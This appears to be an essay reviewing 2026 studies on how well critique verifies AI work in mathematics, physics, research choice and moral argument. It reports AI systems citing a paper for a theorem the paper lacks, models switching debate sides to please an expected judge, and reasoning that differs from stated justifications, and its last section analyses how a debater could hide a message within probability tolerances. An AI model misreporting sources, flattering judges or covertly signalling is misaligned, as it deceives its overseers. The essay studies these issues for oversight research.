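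*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that AI agents wrote with some human direction. They proved a known theorem of Alexander Grothendieck, that certain algebraic measurements of a space are zero above the space's dimension. The proof checker, Lean, accepted the first version, which had no *sorries*, the placeholders for missing proofs. An expert reviewer still found serious problems in the definitions, the generality of the theorems and the way the code was organised for others to use. The agents responded well to feedback that a machine could check locally, but they remained weak at choosing definitions. Ilin and Nugent were mainly concerned with whether other people could build on the work, and they don't report that the agents had proved the wrong theorem.

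### Research proofs in ordinary language

Most research mathematics is still written for human readers. On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians launched a challenge called First Proof by publishing ten problems from their own research and withholding the solutions for about a week. ProofCouncil entered the second round of this challenge in June.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems, with limited human supervision and some expert feedback. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the proofs were probably correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Less than a week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, the company no longer believed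 its proof of the second problem was correct. OpenAI's researchers had thought this proof was likely to be correct, even though they had good reason to avoid announcing a false one.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a system in which one part writes proofs and another checks them. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of it and had another model review the results as if for a journal. Twelve proofs of six problems passed this review, and most of the mathematicians who assessed them accepted nine. Of the other three, one misread the question, one was inadequate and one was critically flawed. Misreading the question is like writing a faulty formal statement, because even a valid proof would have answered the wrong question.

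The critically flawed proof, for the seventh problem, relied on a claim about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a space's overall shape. For the surface of a cube, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, or 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The symmetry that moves every point of the surface to the opposite point swaps the corners in pairs, and the edges and faces too, so each count is even and so is the total. The claim was that the Euler characteristic is also even for any space of the relevant kind with a symmetry that swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed.

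This reasoning can fail if the space needs infinitely many pieces. An infinite-dimensional sphere can be built from two pieces in each dimension, which the symmetry swaps, so the alternating sum 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 + ... does not converge. A more general definition of the Euler characteristic still applies and gives 1, which is odd. This example shows why the pairing argument needs a finiteness assumption, which the proof left out. It doesn't contradict the proof's claim, which was about finite-dimensional spaces.

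A critic who suspects this step will find it hard to prove it wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that GPT-5.4 had difficulty precisely disproving it because explicit counterexamples are scarce online and were missing from the model's knowledge. An unsound objection was easier to find, namely that the proof assumed certain groups of symmetries can be written as matrices. That isn't true in general, but it was an accepted convention for this problem. To test the critic on the real error, the researchers cut the second half of the proof and stated the convention explicitly. This false proof might well have survived under a rule, such as critique-resilient correctness, that accepts any answer without a checkable witness against it.

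Aletheia's accepted proof of the eighth problem raised a different difficulty. Three outside specialists judged it correct before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, so Feng and colleagues asked more people. Of the seven experts eventually consulted, five called the proof correct. The other two thought it incomplete, but none said it contained an error. The seven disagreed only about how much detail a publishable proof needs. A counterexample can't settle that disagreement, so a proof's survival may depend on how much a particular referee is willing to fill in.

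For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 experts to referee 39 anonymous proofs from four AI systems. The organisers rated 17 of the proofs as essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. ProofCouncil's rejected proof of the eighth problem relied on an assertion that the referees thought was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, so they debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. A research proof can therefore fail because it leaves a step unproved, even if every sentence in it is true.

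The referees often found that the AI systems proved routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A critic who checked steps at random would mostly see the careful ones. But some of the worst gaps were easy to expose. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the result it had been asked to prove. Anyone who opens that paper can see that it contains no such theorem.

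On the fifth problem, the same system made a mistake that is much harder to explain to an outsider. It cited a real result but said that the result held everywhere. The result holds only *almost* everywhere, so there may be exceptions with a total probability of zero. Ignoring such exceptions is harmless in many arguments, but here they were the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find the error subtle. A judge without the referees' training might dismiss the correct objection as a quibble.

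Surviving critique is therefore much stronger evidence of truth when the critics and judges understand the hardest step. Three-quarters of the proofs that passed Aletheia's automatic checks were good, so the checks are useful, but a mathematician who relied on any one of them would be taking a considerable risk.

### Calculations that take days to repeat

A physicist can have trouble showing that a long calculation is wrong, but the answer is often a single number that someone else can calculate independently. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems of this kind from specialists. One asks for a characteristic time of a black hole-like object in four dimensions. A researcher would find a published calculation in five dimensions, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the endpoints, where the equations break down. The work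 took a co-author of the published calculation about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days before modern AI agents existed.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions, so they accepted answers under each convention the agents had used. The reference solution acts as a critic here, and correct answers can be rejected if it is wrong or allows only one convention.

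Such false rejections make up a growing share of all rejections as models improve. Suppose the reference answers are wrong for 4 per cent of problems, the model's mistakes are independent of the specialists', and two wrong answers never match.

| Model's error rate | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 2% | 6% | 66% |

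When a model is weak, researchers can reasonably assume that a mismatch between its answer and the specialists' reference answer is the model's fault. Once the model makes fewer mistakes than the specialists, a mismatch is more often a reason to recheck the reference answer.

Agreement remains strong evidence, because two calculations with unrelated mistakes will rarely give the same unguessable number. It is weaker evidence if the mistakes could be related. Chandra and colleagues found that most agents did nearly as well without access to the web, which suggests that they have memorised much of the literature. If a published formula is wrong, a model that remembers it and a specialist who looks it up could reach the same wrong answer.

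In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six existing problem sets and found many false rejections. On the three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed only 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or poor grading. For example, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for numbers instead of formulas.

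On four of the six sets, however, the physicists audited only questions where every one of the model's attempts had been marked wrong. This can reveal correct answers that were marked wrong, but not wrong answers that were marked correct because they matched a wrong reference answer. The selection also affects the corrected scores. On the physics questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 47 to 79 per cent, while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had scored zero on the 86 dropped questions, removing them alone would have raised its average to about 82 per cent. The increase is therefore only as reliable as the physicists' judgement that those questions were faulty.

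Another set, CritPt, provides better evidence. The published score for GPT-5.6 Sol was 32 per cent on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues took 56 of them, left the wording unchanged and had the auditors derive their own answers. The model then scored 83 per cent. Leaving out 14 problems can't account for a gap that large, so much of it must come from how the answers were produced and graded.

### Choosing what to work on

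As Chandra and colleagues point out, a physicist reaches a definite calculation only late in research, after someone has built a theory and decided what to ask of it. Nobody can check that decision by repeating a calculation. If a critic objects that a project will teach us little, the quickest way to test the objection may be to carry out the project.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tested whether models could at least predict experts' opinions about research. Given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, the best model chose the one experts had labelled better 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

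With 92 pairs, someone who guessed would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. If the model really does pick the better proposal 60 per cent of the time, its choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with about 3.3 for a person who is right 77 per cent of the time. For two proposals that seemed equally good beforehand, the model's choice would raise the chance that the one it picked is better from 50 to only 60 per cent.

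These figures also treat the experts' labels as the truth. People match the labels only about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that informed people often disagree about such proposals. The experts may also share a fashionable view that later looks misguided. A better test would use old proposals whose results are now known, provided the models hadn't read about the results. Until someone runs such a test, when a research plan survives critique, it mainly shows that the critic found no obvious defect, such as an experiment that can't distinguish between two hypotheses.

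### Questions without an agreed answer

People don't agree on what would count as the right answer to many moral questions, so researchers can't measure how often true answers survive critique. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether models argue better for what they believe. They put each of 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to four models five times. They counted a model's most common answer as its belief, and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated the remaining 145 questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

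All four models won more often when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that models often share opinions as well as errors, so a debater who argued for its own belief may often have been telling the judge what the judge already thought. The results fit this, since the judge chose the same side of a given question in 78 to 86 per cent of its verdicts, even though the debaters changed.

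Two other results suggest that the verdicts didn't simply follow the quality of the arguments. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model believed, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. And when the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. A position may therefore survive such a debate because of the judge's opinions or the order of the speeches.

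Before some debates, Carro and colleagues also described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched without a description. If developers rewarded models for winning debates about morality, the models might learn to detect and repeat the judge's views.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) proposes scoring how well a model defends its moral judgements, whatever they are. Suppose a model advises a nurse to break a promise to one patient in order to warn another about a danger. A judge model first identifies the type of argument, in this case an argument from consequences. Each type has standard critical questions, which here include how likely the consequences are and whether there are others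 to consider. The judge adapts the questions to the case, and the model answers them. Two judge models then score whether the answers are reasonable to believe, are relevant and give enough support for the conclusion.

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. The models generally defended their answers well. Their most common weakness was giving too little support for the conclusion. This was associated with hedging rather than with short answers. The method also caught defences that contradicted themselves or relied on false premises. The two judges agreed about 90 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed.

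The models' private reasoning held up better under questioning than the justifications they gave to the user. Each model whose reasoning was available used one type of argument to reach its decision and another to justify it on at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas. Some of these differences may be classification errors, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the classifying. It was also one of the two judges and one of the nine models tested. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was only a summary generated by the provider. But if even part of the difference is real, a user who attacks the stated justification may not be testing the argument that led to the decision.

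The scores are meant to be neutral between moral theories. Two models could both get full marks for opposite answers, one that the nurse should break the promise and the other that she should keep it. If one of these answers is right, the method gives no reason to think it is the higher-scoring one. A high score is evidence only that a judgement doesn't have certain faults.

Defensibility could replace truth in morality only if being right simply meant being able to answer every objection. Habermas kept a view like this for moral rightness after he had given it up for truth, and Wright thought superassertibility might suit morality too. Even on these views, a good score would only be a proxy for being right. Habermas required a discussion among the people affected, as Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge, but in their test one model answers another's list of questions, and a patient might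 raise an objection that isn't on the list.

Defensibility is still worth having for reasons unrelated to truth. If a hospital has one bed left and two equally urgent patients, either choice may be permissible, but the patient who is turned away deserves an honest and coherent explanation. A developer who wants models to give such explanations can reasonably measure how well they do it, but should not treat a high score as evidence that the hospital chose the right patient.

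### True statements that mislead

Sometimes an argument misleads the judge without containing anything false for a critic to find. Suppose a bridge has 40 serious defects, 30 from bad design and 10 from poor maintenance, and any five are enough to show that it is unsafe. A debater who wants to blame the maintenance crew describes five of the maintenance defects. Every statement is true, and the judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe but gets the wrong idea of why. The opposing debater, who has to argue that the bridge is safe, would damage its own case by mentioning the 30 design defects.

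Holland and colleagues worked out how much room a debater has to do something similar in the version of doubly-efficient debate that uses probabilities. Both sides estimate the probability at each step from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small differences between their estimates. A proposer can use this tolerance to send a hidden message by shifting every probability slightly up for one message or slightly down for the other.

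A larger shift makes the message clearer but also makes a successful challenge more likely. In the simplest case of the theorem, where small errors have the least effect on the conclusion, a shift of up to about 0.04 percentage points changes the proposer's chance of winning by less than 3 percentage points. Nobody could notice such a shift in a single step, but the information in the transcript grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so it becomes substantial after roughly six million steps. Similarly, several million tosses would expose a coin that lands heads 50.04 per cent of the time, though ten would not.

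A debate of six million steps is far longer than any that people have judged, so this trick isn't a pressing danger. But debaters who use ordinary language have much more leeway than a fraction of a percentage point, since they choose their examples, emphasis and order of points. Holland and colleagues haven't tested their theory on language models. Their theorem also measures only how much information the transcript carries about the hidden matter, not whether the judge notices it or comes to believe something false.

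One proposal is to let the critic challenge the average error over many steps as well as the error in a single step. If the probabilities are consistently shifted in one direction, the average reveals the shift even when every step is within the tolerance. With a window of 10,000 steps, the critic could detect a shift of about 0.007 percentage points, and a proposer who stayed below that would need about 40 times as many steps to send the same message. However, the judge would have to check the whole window instead of one step.

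This check wouldn't help in the bridge example, where every statement is accurate and the bias lies in the choice of defects. To catch that bias, the rules would have to reward a critic for pointing out what an argument omits, even when its conclusion is true.
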